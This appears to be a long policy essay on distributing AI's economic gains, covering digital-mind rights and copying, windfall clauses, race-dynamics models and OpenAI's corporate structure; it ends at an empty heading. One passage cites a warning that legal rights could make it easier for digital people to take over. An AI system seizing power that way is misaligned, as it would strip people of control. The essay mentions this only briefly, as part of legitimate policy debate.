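Experts may never agree whether a given AI matters morally for its own sake. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) assumes that an AI with a full humanlike range of conscious experience would be a person, and that one with no experience would fall far short of being one. He expects people to build systems that could reasonably be placed in either group. People may sacrifice real human interests for machines that have none if they give such systems full rights, and may enslave and kill millions of persons if they don't.

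One compromise would be to give an AI with a 15% chance of being a person 15% of a share. Schwitzgebel considers the same idea for votes and finds it unsatisfactory, because an AI that was a person would be a second-class citizen, and enough AIs that weren't persons could still swing an election. He would prefer that developers not build systems whose status is unclear, though he admits that this could block very valuable technology.

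Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI with no feelings could have both of Rawls's capacities and would then be a person with valid claims on society, so they think consciousness is the wrong test. They don't think any current system qualifies. On their view, an AI that did qualify would be owed something, but not necessarily the same payment as a human, because its needs would differ. It would have no use for health care, for example, but might need someone to maintain its hardware.

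The case for inclusion is strongest for an AI with a mind much like ours. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary one called Emma, who must live under society's rules but can't vote, own property or sign contracts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue, because these rights could prevent massive harm. It also warns that some rights could give digital people more legitimate power, making it easier for them to take over.

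If a promise doesn't mention digital minds, courts and legislatures will decide whether it covers them. American law already treats corporations as persons for some purposes, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen US states have considered bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood. A promise to "every person" might therefore include an AI in one state and exclude it in another. "Every human being" is clearer, but leaves open whether someone who moved their mind onto a computer would still qualify after their body died.

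### What copying does to equal shares

Suppose 100 people divide $1 million a year equally, and one of them is a digital mind that makes 999 copies of itself. The table shows the yearly payments under two simple rules.

| | Each of the other 99 people | The copier and each copy | Copier and copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| One share per head | $910 | $910 | $910,000 |
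| One share split among all copies | $10,000 | $10 | $10,000 |

A fund could divide $1 million equally among 100 recipients, one of which then makes 999 copies of itself before the money is paid out. If every copy gets a full share, the original and its copies hold 1,000 of the 1,099 shares and take 91% of the money. If they must split one share, nobody else loses anything, but each of them gets only $10. The order of copying can also affect the amounts. If the original gives each new copy half of what it still has, the first copy gets $5,000, the second $2,500 and the tenth less than $10.

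Schwitzgebel points out that some digital minds might also be able to merge. Under the first rule, such a mind could split just before each payment and recombine afterwards. Under the second, copies that wanted to stay separate would be poor unless they merged, which for them might resemble death.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who creates a new mind to set aside enough money to support it. At a 4% return, an income of $10,000 a year requires $250,000, so 999 copies would cost about $250 million. Copying would no longer take money from other people, but only the rich could afford to do much of it.

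A limit on copying digital minds may look like discrimination, because a similar rule for humans would restrict reproductive freedom. Shulman and Bostrom propose testing such a limit by asking whether people would accept the same rule for themselves. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, they would probably limit births or require parents to post a bond, because no welfare system could survive otherwise. A limit on copying can pass this test if it applies to anyone who can reproduce that fast, whatever they are made of.

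### Votes

The same problem affects votes, the most familiar form of equal control. If it cost $100 to create a copy and run it until election day, someone could outvote 100 million humans for about $10 billion. Bostrom and colleagues describe a trilemma: a democracy could deny equal votes to some persons, limit the creation of new voters, or let people buy votes by making copies. The third option would waste money on copies made only to vote, and would leave anyone who couldn't or wouldn't pay with little influence.

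They sketch a version of the first option in which everyone who has a vote at the start keeps it, and their existing children get one when they come of age. After that, anyone who creates a new voter must share their own vote with it. The copier in the example and its 999 copies would each have a thousandth of a vote. The rule also covers minds that aren't exact copies but are designed to vote the same way, if officials can trace who made them.

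The rule would also apply to human children. If a couple later had four children and the family divided its two votes equally, each member would have a third of a vote, while each member of a childless couple would keep a full vote. Over generations, this could produce the permanent classes that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in Alaska. Hanson has suggested giving more voting power to minds that run on faster computers, so that nobody could gain by running many slow, cheap copies. That weighting would also give more power to minds that can afford faster computers.

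Of the three options, only limiting the creation of voters keeps votes both equal and hard to buy. But it would be difficult to enforce, because officials would have to know what was running on a great many computers.

### Sharing the world with digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom also consider what happens when digital minds greatly outnumber humans. Such minds might need very few resources. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, spending it on them would provide 120 times as much life. Shulman and Bostrom call beings that are superhumanly good at turning resources into wellbeing "super-beneficiaries". A strict utilitarian, who wants to maximize total wellbeing, would have to give them everything and let humanity perish once humans stopped being useful.

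An equal basic income could also become unaffordable if digital minds received it and could copy themselves. An economy of $6 quadrillion could pay $40,000 each to at most 150 billion recipients. With enough computers, a single digital mind whose copies doubled in number every week would reach that limit in about 37 weeks. Shulman and Bostrom therefore prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. They suggest that, given enough wealth, humans might find this at least 90% as good as having everything.

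*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that treating people equally doesn't require paying them equally. Few people think disability benefits discriminate against those who don't need them, so a government could pay humans more because they cost more to keep alive. It adds that minds aren't efficient just because they are numerous, and that Shulman and Bostrom never explain the 90% figure.

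The point about disability benefits answers the charge of discrimination well, but it doesn't solve the problem of numbers. Even if each digital mind received only $40 a year, payments to the copies would exhaust the economy after about ten more doublings. There would still have to be some limit on copying, or on how much copies can claim from the fund.

The 90% figure depends on what people want resources for. By Jones's formula with risk aversion of 2, an income of about $57,000 a year is worth 90% as much as unlimited wealth, so a sufficiently rich economy could provide that income with 0.01% of its resources. But if years of life increase in direct proportion to resources, and people value those years as Bostrom assumes, 0.01% is worth only about 0.1% as much as having everything. A tiny reserved share could keep humans comfortable, but a drafter who also wants to give them the longest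 possible lives would have to reserve far more.

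## Writing a windfall commitment for companies

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sketched a windfall clause with a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars of profit a year. A company that signed would pay its shareholders as usual up to the ceiling and give everything above it to all of humanity, in equal parts or by some other universal moral standard. States could similarly promise to share the excess if their output ever passed, say, 90% of the world's. Bostrom thought that signing would cost a company almost nothing, because no company could seriously expect to reach the ceiling.

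In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in enough detail for a lawyer to work from. They define a windfall as a profit of roughly 1% of gross world product or more, and they found no company that had ever earned that much. They offer the clause as a starting point for discussion and say they are "not very confident" that companies ought to adopt it.

### The brackets

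The clause works like an income tax with rising rates. The amount a company owes each year depends on its pre-tax profit, counted across the whole corporate group, as a share of that year's GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company earning $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion in 2010 dollars.

| Part of the year's profit | Rate | In the example | Company owes |
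|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of GWP | 0% | First $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% of GWP | 1% | Next $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% of GWP | 20% | Remaining $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% of GWP | 50% | Nothing | $0 |
| Total | | $5 trillion | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away just under 10% of its profit. Under Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling it would give away $4 trillion, or 80%.

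O'Keefe and colleagues chose this design to meet six requirements:

- **Transparency:** outsiders can easily check what a company owes.
- **Scale-sensitivity:** the amount depends on the size of the world economy, since a profit that looks extraordinary today might look ordinary after decades of fast growth.
- **Adequacy:** the payments are large enough to matter.
- **Commitment before the windfall:** the company pays small sums early, which gives everyone practice and makes it harder for the company to claim later that it never meant to be bound.
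- **Incentive alignment:** earning more always leaves the company better off. Bostrom's ceiling fails this test, because the company would keep nothing above it.
- **Competitiveness:** companies that sign can still compete with companies that don't.

Whether the payments are enough depends on their purpose. $488 billion divided equally among 8.3 billion people is about $59 each. The next table shows how much larger a company's profits would have to be to pay for a real floor.

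| Profit, as a share of GWP | Company owes, as a share of GWP | Company owes, as a share of its profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 0.209% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.809% | 18% |
| 16.4% | 5% | 31% |

Even if the economy grew so large that the $40,000 floor cost only 5% of output, a company would need profits of more than 16% of GWP to fund it alone. O'Keefe and colleagues find even 10% hard to imagine, since a company with a 20% profit margin would then collect half of all the revenue in the world. At these rates, the clause could help fund a guaranteed floor but could hardly cover its full cost.

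The brackets also raise much less if several companies share the windfall. If one company earned 4.5% of GWP, it would owe about 0.7% of GWP. If five companies earned 0.9% each, they would owe 0.04% between them, about one eighteenth as much, although their shareholders would be just as rich. A drafter who expects several winners could lower the thresholds, or base the rate on the combined profits of all the companies that sign.

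### What companies would owe today

Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $159 billion before tax in 2025, when world output was about $117 trillion. Its profit was about $42 billion above the first threshold, so it would have owed about $420 million, or roughly 0.25% of its profit. Apple was the most profitable technology company in 2018, but it earned about 0.06% of world output and would have owed nothing. OpenAI loses billions of dollars a year, so it would owe nothing, however much its shares were worth.

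Alphabet's bill depends on how economists measure world output. Adjusting for price differences between countries would raise measured world output enough to put Alphabet below the threshold. The clause should therefore specify the measure, the body that publishes it and the date the figure becomes final.

Profit is also easy to reduce on paper. A company can spend whatever it earns on research and data centres and report very little profit for years while becoming immensely powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on the company's market value instead, because managers can't push that down without angering shareholders. But the company might then have to pay in a year when it made no money. It could pay in new shares instead of cash, which would give the recipients part of its future profits.

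### What signing costs

To estimate the cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit in 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. They discount the payments at 10% a year because investors value distant payments less than immediate ones. This gives the payments a present value of $64.9 billion, and multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of $649 million. That is about 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year.

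The $649 million figure doesn't match a 10% discount rate. The formula in their report multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay, but discounting at 10% means dividing by 1.1. Multiplying by 0.9 is the same as discounting at 11.1%, and the difference compounds over 41 years. The correct present value is $488.12 billion × 11 ÷ 1.1<sup>41</sup>, or about $107.8 billion. (The 11 is the value of receiving $1 now and $1 every year after.) The expected cost is then $1.08 billion, about 2.6 times Gilead's donations.

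Other assumptions affect the expected cost much more than this error does. With a discount rate of 5%, the expected cost would be about $14 billion. If the company had a 10% chance of a windfall only ten years away, it would be about $207 billion even with the 10% discount rate. Signing is cheap only while the windfall looks distant and unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a company that sees a clear prospect of a windfall has much less reason to sign.

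In return, the company might find it easier to recruit researchers who care about its social effects, and governments might be less inclined to seize its assets. In 1946, Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, feared criticism and nationalisation over its huge profits from the uranium used in the first atomic bombs. It offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare, but the governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to how much the company had made.

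### Why American law probably permits it

Shareholders might object that directors have no right to give away their money. O'Keefe and colleagues base their answer mainly on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there rarely second-guess a business decision that directors make honestly and with reasonable care, and they accept goodwill as a benefit to the company. Gifts must be reasonable in size, and judges have used the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware case on this question, the court approved a gift to a museum that the parties valued at anywhere from 7% to 17% of the company's net income.

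Payments under a windfall clause could far exceed these amounts. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. Zuckerberg later made more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been an absurd salary for the head of a small start-up, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

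The argument works well for a company with a 1% chance of a windfall in 41 years. It is weaker for one whose directors privately expect a windfall within ten years, because the expected cost could exceed the company's annual profit. These directors should record their estimate of the cost and the benefits they expect in return. Shareholders would normally have three years from the signing to sue, so if a company signs early, that period will probably have ended before it owes anything substantial.

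The promise must also legally bind the company. American courts often enforce promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing in return, but a contract would be safer if it also required something of the recipient, such as setting up a system to distribute the money.

### Who receives the money

O'Keefe and colleagues want whoever distributes the money to use it effectively, answer for how they use it, and have legitimacy in the eyes of the people it is meant to help. Companies must also find the arrangement acceptable, or they won't sign. The report sketches three possible recipients:

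- **A grant-making fund** run by experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would pay for whatever improved human welfare most.
- **A trust** with every living person as an equal beneficiary. It could pay cash or invest the money for later.
- **A set of specialist teams** that would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals.

Only the trust would guarantee universal benefit. The expert fund might do more good per dollar, since some health programmes achieve more than cash does, but it could leave whole countries with nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest reserving a fixed sum for projects in each country, possibly in proportion to population. They would also bar the fund's managers from approving grants that mainly benefit the managers' home countries, and would give an outside party a contractual right to sue managers who misuse the money.

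### How a clause could make a race safer

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) ask whether such a promise would make companies more careful. They build on Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race. Each company has a capability, which is how fast it could develop the technology if it ignored safety. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and higher safety slows it down. The company with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the probability that the world avoids disaster.

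A disaster is worth 0 to every company, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. If a rival wins safely, each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is how bad losing is for that company. An enmity of 1 means that losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability, enmity is 0.5, and everyone knows both numbers. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, the runner-up can expect half of 0.4, or 0.2, from losing. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, and winning would then be worth just under 0.2, so it has no reason to try. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would do better by overtaking, so the leader stops at 0.4 and the world has a 40% chance of avoiding disaster. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

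Under a windfall clause, the winner gives a fixed share of the prize to good causes. Losers usually prefer this to a rival keeping all the money, which lowers enmity and raises the winner's safety. In the table, every company values the donated part at 0.8 of what it would be worth to the winner as profit.

| Share of prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Expected value to the winner | Expected value to each loser |
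|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The winner does better by giving away half the prize than by keeping it all, because it is much more likely to survive and enjoy the other half. But most of the reduction in risk comes from large pledges. O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets take about 10% of a $5 trillion profit, and a pledge of that size would raise the chance of avoiding disaster only from 40% to 44%. A drafter who wants to slow a race needs much higher rates than one who wants to fund good causes.

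Bova and colleagues also consider companies that have to decide before they know who is ahead. In their main example, two companies have random capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 0.5. The average chance of disaster is about 23%, and both companies would gain from pledging the whole prize if they valued the donated money at about 0.6 or more. Each company gains more from the clause when the race is more dangerous. With five companies, the chance of disaster rises to about 45%, and they would accept the same pledge even if they valued the donations at only 0.33.

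Companies would often still want a windfall clause after learning who was ahead. But a leader so far in front that it could be completely safe without losing its lead would gain nothing from signing. The model therefore gives no reason to expect a commitment from that company, the one most likely to win.

The clause in the model takes effect only if every competitor signs, so any one of them can block it. The model also assumes that safety always slows development, that there is one winner, and that a disaster ruins all the companies equally. Its most doubtful assumption is that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues show that companies would rarely want to abandon the clause during the race, but once the race has ended safely, the danger that made the promise worthwhile has passed. A winner that had pledged everything would get 0.8 by paying and 1 by breaking the promise.

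### A clause that gives executives more to race for

The model treats donations as equally valuable to everyone. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that they might be worth far more to the person who decides where they go. Without a windfall clause, a founder who owns 10% of a company can spend 10% of its profits. If the company gives away half its profits and the founder chooses the recipients, the founder can spend 5% of the profits personally and direct another 50% to favoured causes. The donated money can't pay for personal luxuries, but it could fund political campaigns and institutions on a larger scale than any private person has managed. Rivals with opposite politics would then have even more reason to try to win the AI race.

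In the race model, suppose the winner pledges half the prize and values the donations as much as profit, while the losers think the winner's causes are nearly as bad as a disaster and value the donations at only 0.1. Losing safely is then worth 0.3 instead of 0.5. With the same lead of 0.2, the clause lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 40% to 29%.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose independent recipients, so the objection doesn't apply to their proposal as written. Larks replies that executives would probably have great influence over how a company set up its trust, and that boards full of a founder's friends would not restrain them. Larks proposes that all the companies name the same beneficiaries in advance, and one option is an equal cash payment to every person. A drafter should adopt this remedy, or at least bar executives from choosing the trustees or directing grants. Equal payments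 might do less good per dollar than well-chosen grants, but executives would have no reason to fight over who receives the money.

### Moving or hiding profits

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would look hard for loopholes. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the commitment bind the parent company and count the profits of every subsidiary, wherever they are earned. They point out that American companies can't lawfully pay dividends out of money they need to meet their debts, so a company couldn't hand its cash to shareholders just before a payment fell due.

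A more serious problem is that a signatory could sell the technology to a company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues respond with the example of an AI system whose future profits are worth $3 trillion today, of which shareholders would keep $1 trillion after meeting the clause's obligations. The sale price would also count as profit under the clause, so shareholders would lose out by accepting less than $3 trillion.

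This can fail if the company sells the system before its value is widely known. Suppose outsiders value it at $50 billion, and the buyer pays in its own shares, which the company passes to its shareholders. The sale price is too small to trigger the clause. If the buyer later earns the windfall, the original shareholders receive their part of it and owe nothing. To prevent this, the clause should cover the technology as well as the company. For example, it could forbid the company from selling or exclusively licensing its most advanced systems to anyone who has not accepted the same terms.

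Investors may also prefer companies that haven't signed. With a 21% corporate tax rate and no deduction for the donation, a project that returns 20% before tax would return about 12% in the clause's 20% bracket and about 6% in the 50% bracket. Some useful projects would no longer be worth funding. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the public deserves a return on the research and education it has paid for. They also argue that windfall profits are too unlikely to affect investment much today, but this argument weakens as those profits become more likely.

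They also suggest letting new investors claim the windfall ahead of the clause's beneficiaries. This would make it easier to raise money but could gradually leave the clause with little effect. If the clause covered only a company's first 100 shares and the company later issued 900 more, the top rate would in effect fall from 50% to 5%.

### Courts without a remedy

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that any company with large obligations under the clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It might outspend its opponents in court, or bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. If it owed $488 billion a year, raising its chance of escaping one year's payment by a single percentage point would be worth nearly $5 billion. The charity or trust on the other side would have to fight the case before receiving the money.

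Even an honest court might struggle to help if the company breaks its promise before any windfall arrives, by selling its technology. Under English law, for example, the usual remedy is damages for what the other side has lost, which here is a chance of future money. A judge who doubts that the windfall will ever happen may value that chance at very little or dismiss it as speculation. The court could instead order the company to keep its promise, but English courts generally won't do that if the promise was a pure gift, or if keeping it would mean breaking a contract with an innocent buyer. The company could then find it cheaper to break the promise and pay damages than to keep it.

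To help recipients enforce the commitment, the contract could appoint a panel of experts to value the loss, and require the company to disclose its progress regularly and pay both sides' legal fees. O'Keefe and colleagues would also consider giving the recipients part-ownership of the company, and access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in a lawsuit. Part-ownership is more useful than AI access if the company hands over the shares when it signs, because the recipients then don't have to win a lawsuit to get them. The company could break its promise of AI access along with its other promises. No contract would be enough against a company that controlled a superintelligence and could safely ignore the courts.

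### Why not a tax?

A private clause leaves a company to decide what it owes the world, whereas elected governments can compel payment and voters can remove them if they spend the money badly. O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of this objection and agree that a clause doesn't stop any government from taxing the same profits. They defend the clause partly because a company can sign it without waiting for a parliament, and partly because a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. If the United States taxed away the $488 billion and shared it at home, each American would get about $1,400 and people in other countries would get nothing.

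Taxing AI companies has since become a more realistic prospect in the United States. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax on AI companies' equity, while President Trump has explored voluntary government stakes in them. Both plans would share the gains with American citizens, which the newsletter notes raises questions about inequality between countries. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarises Anthropic's proposals for helping displaced workers, which would introduce new kinds of tax only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. A tax is now harder to dismiss as politically impossible, but people outside the taxing country would still need another way to share in the gains.

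Larks points out that a tax and a windfall clause could also add up to more than a company's whole profit, because O'Keefe and colleagues define profit as income before tax. If a government took 55% of each additional dollar and the clause took 50%, the company would lose five cents on each one. Larks would base the clause on profit after tax. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and shorter version of the proposal, suggests excusing the company from further payments once the combined burden passes a reasonable limit. A drafter could allow this relief only for taxes that fund benefits worldwide, so that a national tax doesn't cancel the payments to everyone else.

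### Has any company signed?

In 2023, Larks knew of no company that had signed a windfall clause and set up a legally binding trust to carry it out, and no major AI developer appears to have done so since. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, a related idea that the next section covers.

Recent work has turned from company pledges to government policy. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit organisation, shares its name with the trust that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched, but it doesn't collect or pay out company profits. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policies for governments facing economic disruption from AI, including large-scale job losses, and argues that most governments have barely begun to plan for such disruption.

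In August 2026, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* announced grants to 14 projects, worth $1 million in total plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. One grant helps the Windfall Trust expand its working groups on economic policy in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and start an international one. The grants fund policy research and don't commit OpenAI to giving away any future windfall.

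Other researchers are studying what countries without leading AI companies would need besides money. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* warns that AI's benefits may reach developing countries slowly because they are less able to obtain and use the systems. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* combines redistribution with technology transfer, training and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. A windfall clause could let recipients take part of what a company owes them as access to its systems. The clause would then have to say who sets the price of that access, since a company that set its own price could settle billions of dollars with services that cost it very little.

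## Checking whether a company's promise binds it

OpenAI and Anthropic have not signed windfall clauses, but both have promised to serve humanity and built unusual corporate structures around the promise. A drafter or critic can judge such a promise by asking four questions:

1. What exactly does the company owe? A court can measure 5% of yearly profits, but it can't easily measure "benefit".
2. Who can enforce the promise? Somebody needs the legal right to sue, enough money to do it and a reason to bother.
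3. Who can change it? If the company can rewrite the promise alone, it has only described its current policy.
4. What happens under pressure? The best evidence is what people did when keeping the promise became expensive.

Failing a single check can make a promise worthless. For example, a company might owe an exact sum under a document that its board could cancel next week.

### What OpenAI has promised

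OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Fortune (2026) compared its filings and found that in 2016 and 2017 it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Its mission is now to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Because the mission no longer mentions even distribution, unequal benefits don't violate it. The current mission also leaves out safety, and the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune that this will make it hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety.

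In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a lower bar than superintelligence. It commits to using any influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and says its primary fiduciary duty (a duty to put someone else's interests first) is to humanity. It also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would typically apply when the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

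The promise to stop competing is fairly specific, although OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified. The promise of benefit has no amount, recipient or date, so OpenAI could claim to have kept it by offering a free chatbot or by paying everyone an equal dividend.

The cap on investors' returns was much closer to a definite debt. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit partnership under the nonprofit's control, capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and assigned any excess to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits".

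Each new investor added to the amount that investors could take before the nonprofit received any excess. If some investors put in $10 billion with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and others put in $50 billion with a cap of six times, together they could take $1.3 trillion. Calculating what the promise was worth therefore required knowing all the terms.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the partnership with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose. Board chair Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion. This was about 26% of a company then valued at $500 billion. The foundation will receive more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. The restructuring also removed the cap,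 according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics that tracks whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments.

### A cap compared with a stake

Suppose investors' caps add up to $1 trillion. The nonprofit gets nothing until the investors have received that much, and then it gets everything after that. With a 26% stake, it gets 26 cents of every dollar from the start. If the company pays its owners T trillion dollars in total, the nonprofit receives the same amount under both arrangements when T − 1 = 0.26T, which makes T about 1.35.

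| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit gets under the cap | Nonprofit gets with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $49 trillion | $13 trillion |

If the total were $10 trillion and the nonprofit divided its money equally among 8.3 billion people, each would get about $1,080 under the cap and $310 with the stake. The foundation's stake would have to grow to 90% to match the cap at that total.

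The chance of a windfall determines which arrangement is worth more in advance. If the total will be either $1 trillion or $10 trillion, the cap pays the nonprofit more on average as long as the chance of $10 trillion is above about 4%. A financial adviser who thought a windfall very unlikely could reasonably call the exchange fair to the nonprofit, but someone who believed OpenAI's own account of what AGI might do would probably disagree.

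The stake does have advantages. Taylor stresses that it gives the nonprofit major resources before AGI arrives, and Not For Private Gain accepts that the foundation can start spending sooner. The foundation also already holds the shares, whereas under a cap it would have to collect the excess from a company that had just become immensely rich. But the foundation's percentage would shrink if OpenAI issued new shares and the foundation bought none. A 10% increase in the number of shares would reduce it from 26% to 23.6%.

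A drafter can give the nonprofit shares and also cap what the other owners receive. If the nonprofit held 10% of the shares and all other owners faced a joint cap of $1 trillion, it would receive $50 billion if the company paid out $500 billion in total, and $9 trillion if the company paid out $10 trillion. Investors would pay less for shares with such a cap, and once they reached it they would gain nothing from further profits. Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling has the same weakness.

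OpenAI's main reason for changing its structure was competition. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) argued that it had adapted its structure to pursue its mission while competing with for-profit rivals. This is a serious argument, because a company that can't pay for research may have nothing to share. But the argument gets stronger as AI development gets more expensive, so anyone drafting a windfall commitment should expect to hear it again just before any windfall.

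### Who can enforce OpenAI's mission

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. For OpenAI these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but left the nonprofit in control after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed it to reconsider. This is good evidence that public officials can enforce at least part of a mission to benefit all of humanity.

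Both attorneys general obtained commitments before agreeing not to object. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not investors' profits. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, and the company must report publicly on its progress every year. California's version, the state Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is a signed contract, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it.

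None of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs gives the public a sum of money or a percentage of profits. The rule against considering investors' profits doesn't cover how the company shares its gains. Not For Private Gain had objected in 2025 that the new company's directors would no longer have a duty to put the charitable mission first.

The foundation has a duty to use its assets for the mission, but it can choose how and how fast. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain calculates that this is less than 1% of the foundation's stake, then worth close to $200 billion, and notes that a private foundation would have to spend about 5%. Divided equally among everyone alive, $1 billion would be 12 cents each, and 5% of the stake would be $1.20. The foundation plans to make grants in areas such as curing diseases and helping workers, so most people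 may never receive a payment.

### Who can change it

The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, and the memorandum lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give them up. The board must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, a change of control or the loss of the nonprofit's exclusive right to appoint directors. To block any of these, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the directors were breaching their duties. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's written agreement, but a future attorney general could agree to release the company from it.

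The nonprofit's board is also poorly placed to police the company. According to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only nonprofit director in September 2026 who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second. If the company broke its promise, most of the directors responsible for punishing it would share responsibility for the breach as members of its board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

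Kolter's testimony in 2026 is some evidence that the nonprofit does use its power over safety. He said the safety committee had formally requested delays to two models and had delayed others by asking for more information, and that the company had not resisted. But nobody has yet seen the nonprofit overrule the company about money.

OpenAI has also published new principles. index.vn reports that the 2026 version offers more suggestions to governments and the industry, whereas the 2018 charter made commitments on OpenAI's own behalf. The charter is still on OpenAI's website, as the agreement with California requires. Readers can't tell which document the company would follow if the two conflicted.

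### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust, a duty to use donated money for its stated purpose. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest outside backer, to give OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion. He also asked the court to remove both executives and dismantle the for-profit company, according to Michigan Public (2026).

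OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had come without conditions. The Decoder reports that they also argued the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. The two sides disagreed about whether Musk had the right to sue. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) describes his argument that the law lets donors sue if a charity solicited their money and then misused it.

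The court never decided whether OpenAI had kept its promise. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, Fortune (2026) reported. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk plans to appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

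The argument about dates is useful to drafters. OpenAI contended that Musk was too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment from Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its profit caps, according to the Daily Journal. (Not For Private Gain attributes the removal to the 2025 restructuring.)

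When a company weakens a promise in stages, someone who sues after the first stage may be unable to prove any loss, and someone who waits until the last stage may be too late. A contract can reduce this problem by requiring formal notice of each change and starting a new deadline to sue from each notice.

### OpenAI under pressure

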